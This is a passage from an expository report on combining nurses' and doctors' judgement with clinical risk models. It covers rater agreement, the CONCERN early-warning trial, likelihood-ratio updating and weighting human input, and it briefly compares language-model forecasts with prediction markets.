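Wong and colleagues tested the combined model only on the patients they had used to build it, with a statistical correction for overfitting. Its calibration was good in most surgical specialties but poor in vascular surgery. They suggest that clinicians considered factors SORT omits, such as frailty, the severity of other illnesses and expected technical difficulties. The teams didn't record which of these mattered, so we can't tell whether rating a few of them separately would have worked as well as the overall forecast. Clinicians would probably also have less to add to a model that used the patient's full record than to a formula with six inputs.

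The idea is older than this study. SUPPORT, an American research project, followed 9,105 seriously ill hospital patients for 180 days, according to *Rough set theory based prognostic classification models for hospice referral*. Its model predicts survival from factors including the patient's illness, age, neurological state and physiological measurements. Knaus and colleagues reported in 1995 that the model predicted survival better when combined with physicians' own estimates.

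The American College of Surgeons' risk calculator, as Wong and colleagues describe it, lets a surgeon mark a patient's risk as normal, high or very high and adjusts its prediction accordingly. Its developers based the adjustment on 80 surgeons' ratings of 10 written cases. Wong and colleagues instead fitted theirs to the deaths of real patients, which also shows whether the clinicians' opinions should be given any weight.

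### Whether two raters agree

An item that depends on judgement can give the same patient different scores from different doctors. The usual measure of agreement is *kappa*, which allows for how often two raters would agree by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same mix of answers at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

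In the HEART score for chest pain, for example, doctors give 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five items: history, electrocardiogram (ECG), age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. They score the history by how suspicious the patient's account sounds. Patients with a total of 3 or less can usually go home. If the other four items add up to 3, a patient with a "slightly suspicious" history (0 points) can usually go home, but one with a "moderately suspicious" history (1 point) needs more tests.

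HEART's developers chose the items from clinical experience and weighted them equally, without fitting anything to data. The score has still performed well. *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* describes a test on 2,388 patients at 10 Dutch hospitals, in which 36.4% scored 3 or less. Only 1.7% of those had a major cardiac event within six weeks.

In *HEART Score Agreement Between Attending and Resident Emergency Medicine Physicians*, Mosley, Davis and Truax (2025) had a senior doctor and a trainee separately score each of 75 patients. The senior doctors scored 27 patients at 3 or less, and the trainees scored 23 that low. They put 14 patients on different sides of that cut-off, so they agreed on 61 of 75, or 81%. They would have agreed on about 55% by chance, so kappa is (0.81 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or about 0.58, which is moderate. Mosley and colleagues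 report a kappa of only 0.26, but that figure seems to describe agreement on the exact score.

For a patient with chest pain, "moderate" agreement means that about one time in five, the choice between going home and having more tests depended on which doctor did the scoring. Doctors disagreed about which side of the cut-off a patient fell on in 12 of 50 cases without a standard form and 2 of 25 with one. The form seemed to help, although with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance. With the form, trainees scored higher than the senior doctor on history in 6 cases and on the ECG in 7, so history, the openly subjective item, was not the only source of disagreement.

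The same is true of suspected embolism. At one university hospital, a senior emergency doctor and a trainee separately assessed 271 patients for items from risk scores.

| Item | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Fast heart rate | 0.94 |
| Earlier deep-vein clot | 0.90 |
| Cancer | 0.87 |
| Coughing up blood | 0.76 |
| Signs of a deep-vein clot | 0.54 |
| Embolism more likely than another diagnosis | 0.50 |
| Immobilisation | 0.41 |

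The doctors agreed less on the seemingly factual question of whether a patient had been immobilised than on whether embolism was the most likely diagnosis. Removing the openly subjective item about diagnosis would therefore leave a good deal of disagreement in the score.

A score that includes judgement as one item among several is still more consistent than judgement alone. In *The interobserver reliability of pretest probability assessment*, Rodger, Maser and colleagues (2005) had two doctors assess each of 110 patients. The agreement between the doctors (kappa) was 0.33 for their overall impressions of the risk and 0.62 when a clinical model calculated the risk from each doctor's answers. However, a perfectly consistent score could still omit the most useful information.

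A hospital can also make the judgement more consistent by spelling out how to reach it. *Are medical history data fit for risk stratification* scores HEART's history item by counting three features: pain in the centre of the chest, pain brought on by physical or emotional exertion, and pain relieved by rest or nitrates. A history with all three is highly suspicious, one with two is moderately suspicious, and one with fewer is slightly suspicious. Doctors should agree more often under this rule, but they can no longer use the item to report anything else in the patient's story that worried them.

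### How rating error weakens an item

Disagreement between raters also reduces the weight that a model gives their ratings. If the ratings contain random errors, a regression's fitted coefficient will on average be the true effect multiplied by V/(V + E), where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. The same fraction applies to surgeons' adjustments to operating times. Suppose surgeons rate patients' frailty, and each extra point of true frailty raises the risk of complications by 6 percentage points. If V and E are both 1, half the variation in the ratings is error. A patient rated one point higher is then on average only half a point frailer, so the fitted coefficient will on average be 3 instead of 6.

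The loss is greater when the model has other inputs that are correlated with frailty. V is then only the variation in frailty that those inputs cannot predict. If age and medical history predict half of that variation, V falls to 0.5 while E stays at 1, and the coefficient drops to 2. An unreliable item may therefore look useful on its own but add little to a good model.

Errors have a similar effect on a yes/no item. In the study by Testuz and colleagues, the odds of an embolism were about 6.6 times as high when the doctor thought other diagnoses less likely. If a random fifth of the doctors' answers had been recorded the wrong way round, the embolism rate would have fallen from 48% to 36% in the "less likely" group and risen from 12% to 16% among the other patients. The odds ratio would have fallen to about 2.9.

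A smaller weight is right if future ratings are just as noisy, but it may be wrong in another hospital. Suppose a hospital adopts the frailty model with its coefficient of 3, but its surgeons are less consistent, with an error variance of 3. The right coefficient there is 6 × 1/4, or 1.5, so the model gives every rating too much weight. If the surgeons are much more careful, with an error variance of 0.25, the right coefficient is 4.8 and the model gives their ratings too little weight. Differences in experience could cause such a mismatch. *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism*, a review, reports that doctors' unaided judgement of embolism tends to become more accurate with experience, so a weight fitted to specialists' answers may be too large for trainees'. The same problem could affect nurses' worry scores.

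Raters in another hospital can also be consistent but apply a different standard. Medson and colleagues calculated the Wells score from old records in two ways, because they had to guess how doctors would have answered the subjective item. When they gave all 1,566 patients the item's 3 points, 844 were at high risk, and 21% of those had an embolism. When they gave the points only if the record listed embolism as a possible diagnosis or mentioned a risk score, 147 were at high risk, and 29% of those had an embolism. Real doctors would rarely differ this much, but a hospital where they tick the box for any possible embolism will send many more patients straight to the scanner than one where they tick it only when embolism is their leading diagnosis.

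## Picking up nurses' concern from ratings and charting habits

The Wells score always includes the doctor's opinion, but a nurse's worry about a patient often goes unrecorded unless the nurse acts on it. A hospital that wants its model to use that worry can either ask nurses to rate it or look for signs of it in the records they already keep.

### Worry as a reason to call for help

Many hospitals have a *rapid response team*, critical care staff who come to a ward when a patient is getting worse. Nurses can call the team when a vital sign crosses a set limit or, in some hospitals, because of worry alone. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,634 calls at a hospital in São Paulo. Worry was the only reason for 27% of the calls, and another 39% were made because of both worry and an abnormal vital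 sign.

40% of patients went to intensive care after calls for worry alone, compared with 50% after calls for abnormal vital signs alone. Gentil and colleagues suggest that worried nurses call earlier and so prevent some transfers, but their patients may have been less ill to begin with. Many of the patients in the worry-only group were still seriously ill, even though no vital sign had crossed a limit.

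Records of calls cannot show how much nurses' worry adds to a model, because they leave out patients whom nurses worried about but didn't call about. *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) reports 18,727 measurements with normal vital signs. Nurses were worried at 605 of these and called a doctor 62 times, and more than half of the calls led to a necessary intervention. A hospital that recorded only calls would have missed about nine out of ten of these worries.

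Some of the nurses who didn't call may have been only slightly worried. But *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which many nurses did not call the team even though they were concerned and knew that the patient met the criteria. One reason is fear of speaking up, and ticking a box takes less courage than calling a team.

### Asking nurses to rate their worry

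The Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS) breaks worry down into nine indicators, including changes in breathing, circulation and mental state, agitation, pain, and the patient's own report of feeling unwell. Nurses on three Dutch surgical wards recorded these indicators and their overall worry once per shift, and whenever they became worried. Of 3,522 patients, 102 died unexpectedly or had an unplanned move to intensive or high-dependency care.

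| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Overall worry | 0.81 |
| Nine indicators | 0.85 |
| Early warning score based on vital signs | 0.86 |
| Nine indicators and overall worry | 0.87 |
| Nine indicators and early warning score | 0.91 |

Worry alone predicted less well than vital signs, but adding the indicators to the vital-sign score raised the AUC by 0.05. Part of that gain may come from fitting the indicators' weights to these same patients, whereas the early warning score's weights were fixed. The indicators also predicted better than overall worry, which fits the earlier advice to ask about separate features.

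A single rating is quicker to record. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four Mayo Clinic wards rated each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and again whenever their view changed. A rating of 2 or more meant the nurse thought the patient was deteriorating. Across 31,159 patient-shifts, this *Worry Factor* predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours with an AUC of 0.96.

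That looks far better than the 0.83 that Edelson and colleagues found for NEWS, but the studies had different patients and outcomes, and the Mayo study had only 76 transfers. Its nurses could also raise a rating during an emergency. When they raised one to 4, they had called a doctor or other provider in 98% of cases. Nurses therefore probably gave some high ratings after a crisis had begun, and a transfer an hour later still counted as a correct prediction.

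Romero-Brufau and colleagues also did not test the rating against the same patients' vital signs, which the nurses could see. The AUC of 0.96 therefore reflects everything the nurses knew and does not show how much the rating adds to the vital signs.

Most patients with a high rating also had a modest absolute risk. The average risk of transfer was 0.15% per day, and it rose to 5.8% after a rating of 4. A model can use such a rating to adjust its estimate of a patient's risk, but a hospital that sent every patient with that rating to intensive care would soon run out of beds.

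It is hard to tell from the study how consistent the ratings were. A second, senior nurse rated patients on 611 shifts, and the two nurses agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. But only about 2% of all start-of-shift ratings were 2 or higher, and two nurses rating at random in those proportions would agree about 96% of the time. The 611 shifts may have included a larger share of sick patients, which would make 93% stronger evidence of consistency, but we would need a kappa or the mix of ratings on those shifts to know.

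Independent reviewers confirmed 79% of the deteriorations reported by nurses with at least a year's experience and 68% of those reported by newer nurses. A model could therefore weight each rating by the nurse's experience.

Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues (2024), in *Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale*, compared nurses' observations with NEWS in Belgium. Nurses scored 313 patients on nine signs, such as a staring gaze or a change in behaviour. Within a day, ten patients died, needed an urgent resuscitation call or had an unplanned transfer to intensive care. At a cut-off of 5 points on each scale, the nurses' scale flagged nine of the ten and NEWS flagged three. In a regression that included both scores, each extra point on the nurses' scale raised the odds of one of these events by 70%, and NEWS had no clear effect.

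Ten events are far too few to conclude that NEWS adds nothing. The sample may also have missed patients whose decline nobody noticed, because nurses completed the form when they could or when they were worried.

### Inferring worry from charting

Worried nurses also change how they work. A nurse might check a patient's vital signs every two hours when ward policy requires checks every six. Or the nurse might withhold a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is near 60 instead of the usual 90. Both decisions leave traces in the electronic record, even if the nurse never writes "I am worried".

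*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes a model named CONCERN that looks for signs of concern in nurses' charting. For measurements, it counts how often nurses make entries and ignores the values. It counts 15 kinds of entry, including blood pressure readings, comments attached to a reading, and withheld medicines. Each kind is counted separately at common and uncommon times, so an extra check at 3 a.m. can have a different weight from one on the morning round. The model also looks for 21 topics in nursing notes, including general concern.

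A patient's oxygen saturation can stay at a normal 95% while the patient gets worse, if a nurse keeps turning up the oxygen. The value alone doesn't show the decline, so nurses often attach a comment to the reading to alert doctors, and CONCERN counts that comment.

CONCERN outputs a green, yellow or red score. To see whether it added anything to vital signs, the team put it into one regression with NEWS and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), an older score based on five measurements. The outcome was the first occurrence of death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, unplanned transfer to intensive care or a rapid response call. Compared with low scores, a red CONCERN score multiplied the *hazard*, the rate of such events at any given moment, by 6.7, a high MEWS by 1.7 and a high NEWS by 1.6.

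Charting therefore contained information that the two scores lacked. It is less certain how much of that information concerned the patient's illness, because nurses influence some of these outcomes. A nurse who is about to call the rapid response team may well take another full set of measurements first, and the model is then scored as correct for predicting the nurse's own call.

In the same study, a red CONCERN score was about as strong a sign of an event 48 hours later as a high MEWS or NEWS was of an event 6 hours later. That 42-hour difference is the source of a widely repeated claim that CONCERN detects deterioration 42 hours earlier than other scores. It does not mean that CONCERN turned red 42 hours before the other scores rose in the same patients.

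A model can also use behaviour other than charting as input. In *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* (2023), Steitz, McCoy and colleagues trained a model on the content and frequency of pager messages between hospital staff.

### The CONCERN trial

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested the system in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to display the score or continue usual care. On the 37 units with CONCERN, nurses and doctors saw a coloured icon for each patient that updated hourly. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays.

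| Outcome | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (0.532 to 0.778) |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 0.914 (0.902 to 0.926) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (0.861 to 0.993) |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (1.093 to 1.426) |

The hazard of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN. Rossetti and colleagues also report that stays were 11.2% shorter, but the adjusted ratio and the unadjusted averages both give 8.6%. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

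Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%. The system may have saved lives this way, if patients got intensive treatment early enough to help. The benefit may therefore depend on having free beds, and Liu, reviewing the trial for JournalFeed, advises hospitals to expand intensive care before they adopt the system.

The extra transfers complicate the result for deaths because the analysis followed each patient only until the first event. A patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. A rough calculation suggests that such deaths cannot easily explain the whole difference. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It actually had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers. Even if all 58 extra patients had died, they would account for less than half of the gap in deaths.

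A second possible bias is harder to estimate. The trial excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any of the outcomes. A red icon might prompt doctors to discuss such an order sooner, which would remove some dying patients from the CONCERN group. In the Belgian study, doctors added limits on treatment within a day for 19% of patients with a high score on the nurses' scale and 1% of the others. Comparing how many patients were excluded from each group for this reason, and counting all deaths in hospital, would help to measure any such bias.

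Even if the whole reduction in deaths is real, the trial cannot show how much of it came from the model's use of nurses' behaviour, because the units with CONCERN got a model, a display and staff training together. The supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, the published report of the trial, describes presentations, posters and pocket cards for the staff. An equally prominent icon based on vital signs might have saved as many lives.

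The display could also help without improving anyone's prediction. The nurse who keeps rechecking a patient already knows that something is wrong, and the doctor finds out from the red icon. The benefit then comes from better communication, and a worry rating on the same screen might work just as well. A trial could separate these effects by giving all units the same display and training, but basing the icon on vital signs in some units, worry ratings in others and charting in the rest.

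### How much charting adds to vital signs

Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, studied only prediction. They used records of 63,285 intensive care patients from a database covering 208 American hospitals, and tried to predict death or cardiac arrest at least 12 hours ahead. One method used MEWS, one used how often staff charted each type of observation over 24 hours, and one used both.

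Their main measure was the *F-measure*, which combines sensitivity with *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct:

F = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The last column of the table converts their results into alarms per 10,000 patients, of whom about 270 would deteriorate.

| Method | F-measure | AUC | Correct alarms out of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEWS | 0.16 | 0.67 | 65 of 540 |
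| Charting frequency | 0.19 | 0.67 | 62 of 330 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.71 | 76 of 290 |

Compared with MEWS, the combined model caught slightly more of the patients who deteriorated and raised less than half as many false alarms, but it still missed more than 70% of those patients.

MEWS was a weak baseline. It is a simple sum with a fixed cut-off, and Wan and colleagues gave zero points for any missing measurement. The combined model was a regression fitted to the data, so its weights for the vital signs could have been better than those in MEWS. Some of its advantage may have come from those weights instead of from the charting. A regression on the five parts of MEWS alone would have been a fairer comparison. The charting model was also a fitted regression, but comparing it with the combined model shows what vital signs add to charting, while a hospital that already has vital signs needs to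 know what charting adds to them.

The timing of the data may also make the charting counts look more predictive than they are. For patients who recovered, the 24-hour window ended 12 hours before discharge, when staff have less reason to check them often. Heart rate entries averaged 24.7 for these patients and 37.5 for those who died or had an arrest. Part of that difference could come from routine monitoring of patients who were nearly ready to leave. A model in use has to score patients in the middle of their stay, before anyone knows who will go home.

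### Weighing a rating against an inference

The usual argument for inferring concern is that it takes no extra time. The Mayo nurses completed 31,159 forms over the study, which would take about 87 hours at ten seconds each, probably an optimistic estimate for paper. That is not much for four wards, but nurses already have many other forms to fill in, and a nine-item scale takes longer.

In return, a rating is a clearer sign of concern than the number of measurements. Nurses may check a patient's blood pressure more often because they are worried, because a doctor ordered it or because the shift is quiet. Hospital rules can also raise the count. At the Belgian hospital, nurses calculate NEWS every eight hours for most patients but every four hours on the first day after surgery, or six times a day instead of three. Patients with a high NEWS also get more frequent checks. A model that used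 the raw count would treat routine care after surgery as concern, and the count would sometimes only repeat information already in the vital signs.

A model that relies on charting habits can also miss a very sick patient, because the nurses may be too busy to chart until the end of the shift, when they enter everything at once. Rossetti and colleagues note that software can detect such late entries. But it cannot recover the missing warning, whereas a nurse could still tick a box or call the team during the emergency.

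Charting varies widely between hospitals. The data behind CONCERN came from two sites with different record systems, one with about 5,600 data points per patient and the other with about 1,000. A hospital that adopts such a model should compare each patient's count of chart entries with what its own rules require for that kind of patient, and refit the weights on local data. A worry scale also needs local checks, but its wording stays the same when the record system changes.

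A model that predicts deterioration from charting habits can become inaccurate as soon as a ward changes its policy. Suppose a ward requires checks every six hours. Patients measured four times a day have a 1% risk of deterioration, and those whom nurses choose to measure six times have an 8% risk. If the ward switches to four-hourly checks, everyone gets six measurements, and the old model will give every patient an 8% risk. The patients are no sicker, and the count no longer shows which of them the nurses are worried about. Refitting the model would correct the average risk but would not recover that information. The model would need a new sign of concern, such as measurements beyond the new minimum.

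According to the trial's supplement, the CONCERN team planned to update the model every three months in case nurses changed their charting in response to it, but an interim check found no need for an update. The system also sends an automatic email if the volume of any kind of data departs from past levels. This alert would catch the switch to four-hourly checks, but staff would still have to find the cause and decide whether to trust the scores in the meantime.

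Automatic charting creates a more lasting problem. Monitors at the Belgian hospital already send their readings to the patient's record. If a monitor also takes readings on a timer, the number of entries reflects its settings rather than a nurse's decision. Sarah Rossetti, who led the CONCERN trial, and her colleagues expect nurses to respond by adding more comments to the data, which the model could count instead. That is plausible, but automatic note-taking could weaken this signal too. Hospitals are also trying to reduce charting as a goal in itself, and Rossetti chairs an American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) initiative to cut the burden of documentation.

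Inferring concern from charting habits also raises more questions about nurses' privacy than asking for ratings does. A nurse can leave a worry rating blank, but charting always produces timestamps, which a manager could use to check how closely the nurse followed the measurement schedule. Rossetti and colleagues recommend that shared databases record which user made each entry. This would help a model allow for nurses who always chart more than their colleagues, but it would also make it easier to monitor individuals. Haegdorens and colleagues avoided the issue by collecting nothing that identified the nurses, so they could not adjust for a nurse who gave every patient a high score. A hospital that links either kind of data to individual nurses should decide beforehand who may see it and whether managers may use it in appraisals.

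Both methods depend on a nurse noticing that something is wrong. *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score* cites a Danish study, done before hospitals there adopted NEWS, in which a fifth of ward patients developed abnormal vital signs and nurses were unaware of them in half of those patients. Worry ratings and charting counts are unlikely to identify such patients, so the model also needs their vital signs.

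A hospital could also use charting frequency to decide when to ask nurses about their concern. If a nurse measures a patient much more often than the rules require, the system could display one question, "Are you worried about this patient?" The answer would show whether the extra measurements came from concern or a doctor's order, and nurses would not have to rate every patient on every shift. Nurses would also need a way to record worry without waiting for the question, because the busiest may chart too little to trigger it. None of these studies collected worry ratings and charting counts for the same patients, so it is unclear whether the answer would add much information beyond the count.

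## Fitting and maintaining a model that includes human reports

A ward that asks nurses to answer yes or no to whether they are worried about a patient still has to work out how much each answer should change the patient's estimated risk. Suppose the model gives a patient a 10% risk of deteriorating, and the nurse then flags the patient. In the ward's past records, nurses flagged 30% of the patients who deteriorated and 5% of those who did not. The flag's *likelihood ratio* is 30% divided by 5%, or 6.

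The likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 6 gives 6 to 9, which is a risk of 6/15, or 40%. The absence of a flag also counts as evidence, because it occurs in 70% of patients who deteriorate and 95% of the others. Its likelihood ratio is about 0.74, which lowers the 10% risk to about 7.6%.

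Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients with a 10% risk, 100 deteriorate, and nurses flag 30 of them. They also flag 45 of the other 900. So 30 of the 75 flagged patients deteriorate, compared with 70 of the 925 unflagged ones.

This calculation assumes that the flag is independent of the model's other data given the outcome. Among patients who go on to deteriorate, nurses must be as likely to flag one with a normal pulse as one with a fast pulse, and the same must hold among patients who stay well. In practice, nurses consider the pulse when deciding whom to flag. In the extreme case, they flag every patient with a fast pulse and nobody else. Suppose a patient's risk would be 1.8% (odds of 1 to 54) without information about the pulse, and the model has already raised it to 10% by multiplying the odds by 6 because the pulse is fast. Multiplying by 6 again for the flag gives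 40%, but the flag adds no new information, so the correct estimate is still 10%.

A regression on past patients removes the need for the assumption. With M for the model's risk, R for the updated risk, and F equal to 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag, the hospital fits

ln(R/(1 − R)) = a + b·ln(M/(1 − M)) + c·F.

If the flag is independent of the other data and the model is well calibrated, b is 1, a is ln 0.74 and c is about 2.1. Because c compares flagged patients with unflagged ones, it corresponds to an odds ratio of 6/0.74, or 8.1, rather than 6. If nurses' flags only repeat what the pulse already shows, a and c are both 0 and the flag doesn't change the prediction. Most wards will fall in between. With an odds ratio of 3 and the same number of flags, the patient's risk would be about 23% with a flag and 9% without one.

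Estimating that ratio takes many patients. Even with the 1,000 patients above, 100 of whom deteriorated, the 95% confidence interval around 8.1 runs from about 5 to 14.

### Equal weights or fitted weights

An organisation with too few cases to fit a weight can fix one in advance. Blattberg and Hoch's 1990 study, *Database Models and Managerial Intuition: 50% Model + 50% Manager*, examined five business forecasting situations and assessed giving the model and the manager equal weight. In all five, a combination of model and manager beat either one alone. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, by 0.09 (16%) over the better of the two.

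Averaging the two forecasts equally works well when they are about equally accurate and tend to miss in different ways. If the model and the manager each typically miss by 10 units and their errors are unrelated, the average typically misses by about 7. If the manager typically misses by 20 instead, the average misses by about 11, which is worse than the model alone. Putting four-fifths of the weight on the model would reduce the typical miss to about 9, but the firm needs past results to choose that weight.

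Similarly, people who adjust a model's forecast directly can be right to change it but change it too much. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared economists' adjusted forecasts with the unadjusted output of the same models. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with some significant exceptions, but they tended to be too large. A fitted weight on the human input can reduce that error.

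The two methods that did best in the demand-planning study by Brau and colleagues learn such weights from results. *Integrative Judgment Learning* reweights the planner's adjustment, while *Human-Guided Learning* uses only a flag. *Using Automation as a Tool in Forecasting*, from the University of Arkansas, explains the reasoning behind both. Models are better at finding regular patterns in past sales and separating them from noise, while people are better at accounting for events that follow no pattern.

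A fitted weight corrects for the habits people had when the data were collected. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (Van Hove, 2024), an opinion piece by a consultant at a software company, recommends recording a reason for each adjustment and showing planners where their judgement is biased. That seems sensible, but it will make the old weights wrong once planners change their habits. Suppose a planner always adds 40 units for a promotion that really adds 20, so the fitted regression halves the planner's figure. If feedback teaches the planner to enter 20, the system will add only 10 until someone refits it.

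### Letting the weight vary

A flag may be more informative for some patients than for others. When the model estimates a patient's risk at 30%, the vital signs are usually abnormal, and the nurse is probably reacting to them too. A flag on a patient with a 2% risk is more likely to reflect something that isn't on the chart. If a flag multiplies the odds by 2 in the first case and by 10 in the second, the risks rise to 46% and 17%. The regression can allow for this with one more term, d·F·ln(M/(1 − M)), or the hospital can fit a separate weight for each group of patients the model doesn't distinguish.

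Separate weights spread the data thinly. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, had this problem with 4,974 yes/no questions about real events. Each question had an outside forecast from one of nine sources, mostly prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and panels of human forecasters. Four language models made forecasts without seeing it. Tiwari and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all the questions and another to each source, then mixed the two. The source's own weights counted for

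n/(n + 50),

where n is the number of past questions from that source with known answers. Under the same rule, a ward would give equal say to a risk band's own weight and the ward-wide weight once the band had 50 past patients, and nine-tenths to the band's own weight once it had 450. Because deterioration is rare, a ward would probably need a constant much larger than 50.

Varying the weights by source cut the squared error by only about 1.5% compared with a single set. More flexible machine-learning methods did not do significantly better. A ward could reasonably start with one weight for the flag and add others only if they improve predictions for later patients.

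### Human forecasts and language models

The same data show how much human forecasts can add to language models. The best mix of the four models alone had a mean squared error of 0.0873, and adding the outside forecasts reduced it by 16%, to 0.0732. Adding the models to the outside forecasts reduced the error by 3.35%. For about a tenth of the questions, the outside forecast was statistical rather than human. The models were small or older open ones with no access to the web, so much of what the human forecasts added may have been recent news. On 1,173 later questions, the models' contribution was about as large as before, but the confidence interval included zero.

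Newer models with web search are still less accurate than the market. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gave four models released in 2026 the same search results on 144 prediction-market questions. The models' mean squared errors ranged from 0.217 to 0.244, against 0.176 for the market price, and even a blend weighted towards the market did worse than the market alone. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was given the price, its disagreement with the market fell by about half, but it was still less accurate. An equal mix of human and model is therefore a poor default when one of them already has most of the other's information.

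Tao and colleagues attribute much more of the gap to public information missing from the models' search results than to misreading. For example, one new album had first-week sales of 61,000. Traders had put a 99% chance on more than 50,000, but every search service returned projections of at most 46,000.

A market price is a much stronger input than one person's opinion. According to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the average forecast of several language models had about twice the market's squared error. Earlier research had found such an average about as accurate as a panel of volunteers who each forecast once, whereas traders keep updating the price as they learn from one another. In the data from Tiwari and colleagues, the total weight on the language models fell from 0.20 for the markets and panels with the fewest participants to 0.03 for those with the most.

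All these weights come from past outcomes. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study what a person can do without such outcomes, when nobody knows how accurate the AI system is on the task. They prove that the person can still be sure of benefiting from the system if its errors are negatively correlated with the person's own. If the errors are positively correlated, the person needs stronger assurance that the system is accurate. When GPT-5 and people predicted the results of survey experiments, their errors had a correlation of 0.22, and cautiously combining their predictions reduced squared error by about 3%.

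On questions about events, the correlation was 0.96 and combining the forecasts brought no improvement. That correlation looks doubtful because the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, more than twice what someone would get by answering 50% to everything, which suggests a problem in the data. Byun and Wilder also show that the difficulty disappears once the relationship between forecasts and outcomes is known, because any information that isn't redundant can then improve the prediction. A hospital that records both flags and outcomes can estimate that relationship.

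### Strict nurses, lenient nurses and blank forms

Giving every nurse's flag the same weight is right only if nurses flag patients in the same way. Suppose a strict nurse flags 15% of patients who deteriorate and 1% of the others, while a lenient nurse flags 60% and 20%. For a patient with a 10% risk, a flag from the strict nurse raises the risk to 63%, and one from the lenient nurse raises it to 25%. If the strict nurse doesn't flag the patient, the risk falls to 9%, compared with 5% if the lenient nurse doesn't.

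The hospital can give each nurse a separate adjustment in the regression, but many nurses will have rated only a few patients. Suppose nurses flag 8% of patients on average, and a new nurse has flagged 2 out of 10, which could easily be chance. The usual solution is to pull each nurse's rate towards the average by adding imaginary average patients to the record. Adding 50 of these, 4 of them flagged, gives the new nurse an estimated rate of (2 + 4)/(10 + 50), or 10%. A nurse who has flagged 100 out of 500 patients gets an estimate of 19%.

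The right number of imaginary patients depends on how much the nurses' true rates differ. Fifty suits a ward where those rates typically lie within about 4 percentage points of the average, and a ward with larger differences needs fewer. A *multilevel regression* estimates this number and all the nurses' adjustments together.

A nurse may also flag many patients because the ward assigns that nurse the sickest ones, so the regression should compare nurses on patients with similar model risks. Even then, some of a nurse's apparent leniency could reflect differences between patients that the model's inputs don't capture, which is another reason not to trust a nurse's own rate too quickly.

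Blank forms need their own category. Nurses may leave the box empty because the patient is obviously well, or because they are too busy with an emergency to fill it in. Past records can show which is more common. In this example, blanks are twice as common among patients who deteriorate.

| Nurse's answer | Among patients who deteriorate | Among the others | Likelihood ratio | Risk, starting from 10% |
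|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 5% | 6 | 40% |
| Blank | 20% | 10% | 2 | 18% |
| No | 50% | 85% | 0.59 | 6% |

A system that stored blanks as "no" would give a risk of 7.6% both to patients with a blank form and to patients whose nurse answered no. That is far too low for the first group and slightly too high for the second.

Changing the form can suddenly change what a blank or a "no" means. If the hospital makes the field compulsory, busy nurses will click something to get past it, and the model will lose the warning that blanks used to give because those cases will be mixed in with the real "no" answers. The hospital should track the share of each answer by ward and shift, and refit the weights after any change to the form.

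### Recording the report before showing the score

A nurse who sees a high score before filling in the form may tick the box because of it. The model then counts its own prediction as new evidence. Suppose a ticked box has raised a patient's estimated risk from 10% to 40%. The next nurse sees the 40%, becomes worried and ticks the box again. If the system treats this as a fresh observation, the odds rise from 2:3 to 4:1, a risk of 80%, although nobody has noticed anything new about the patient.

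Refitting the model on flags from nurses who have seen the score would reduce the flag's weight and correct the double counting on average, but it can't recover what a nurse would have reported independently. Tiwari and colleagues measured a loss of this kind by showing the language models the outside forecast before they answered. The models became more accurate, but their answers moved closer to the outside forecast, and the gain an ideal mix could get from them fell by 53%. People reading a risk score may react more or less strongly than language models, but the result shows how a report can become more accurate by itself and less useful as an input.

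The nurse should therefore fill in the form before seeing the score. The system can store the answer with the time, then display the score. If the nurse changes the answer afterwards, the system should store the new one in a separate field. It shouldn't delay an urgent alarm to wait for the form. On wards where the score is always on display, the system should record which score was visible when the nurse answered, so that analysts can check whether nurses flag more patients just after the score rises.

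### When a flag prevents the outcome

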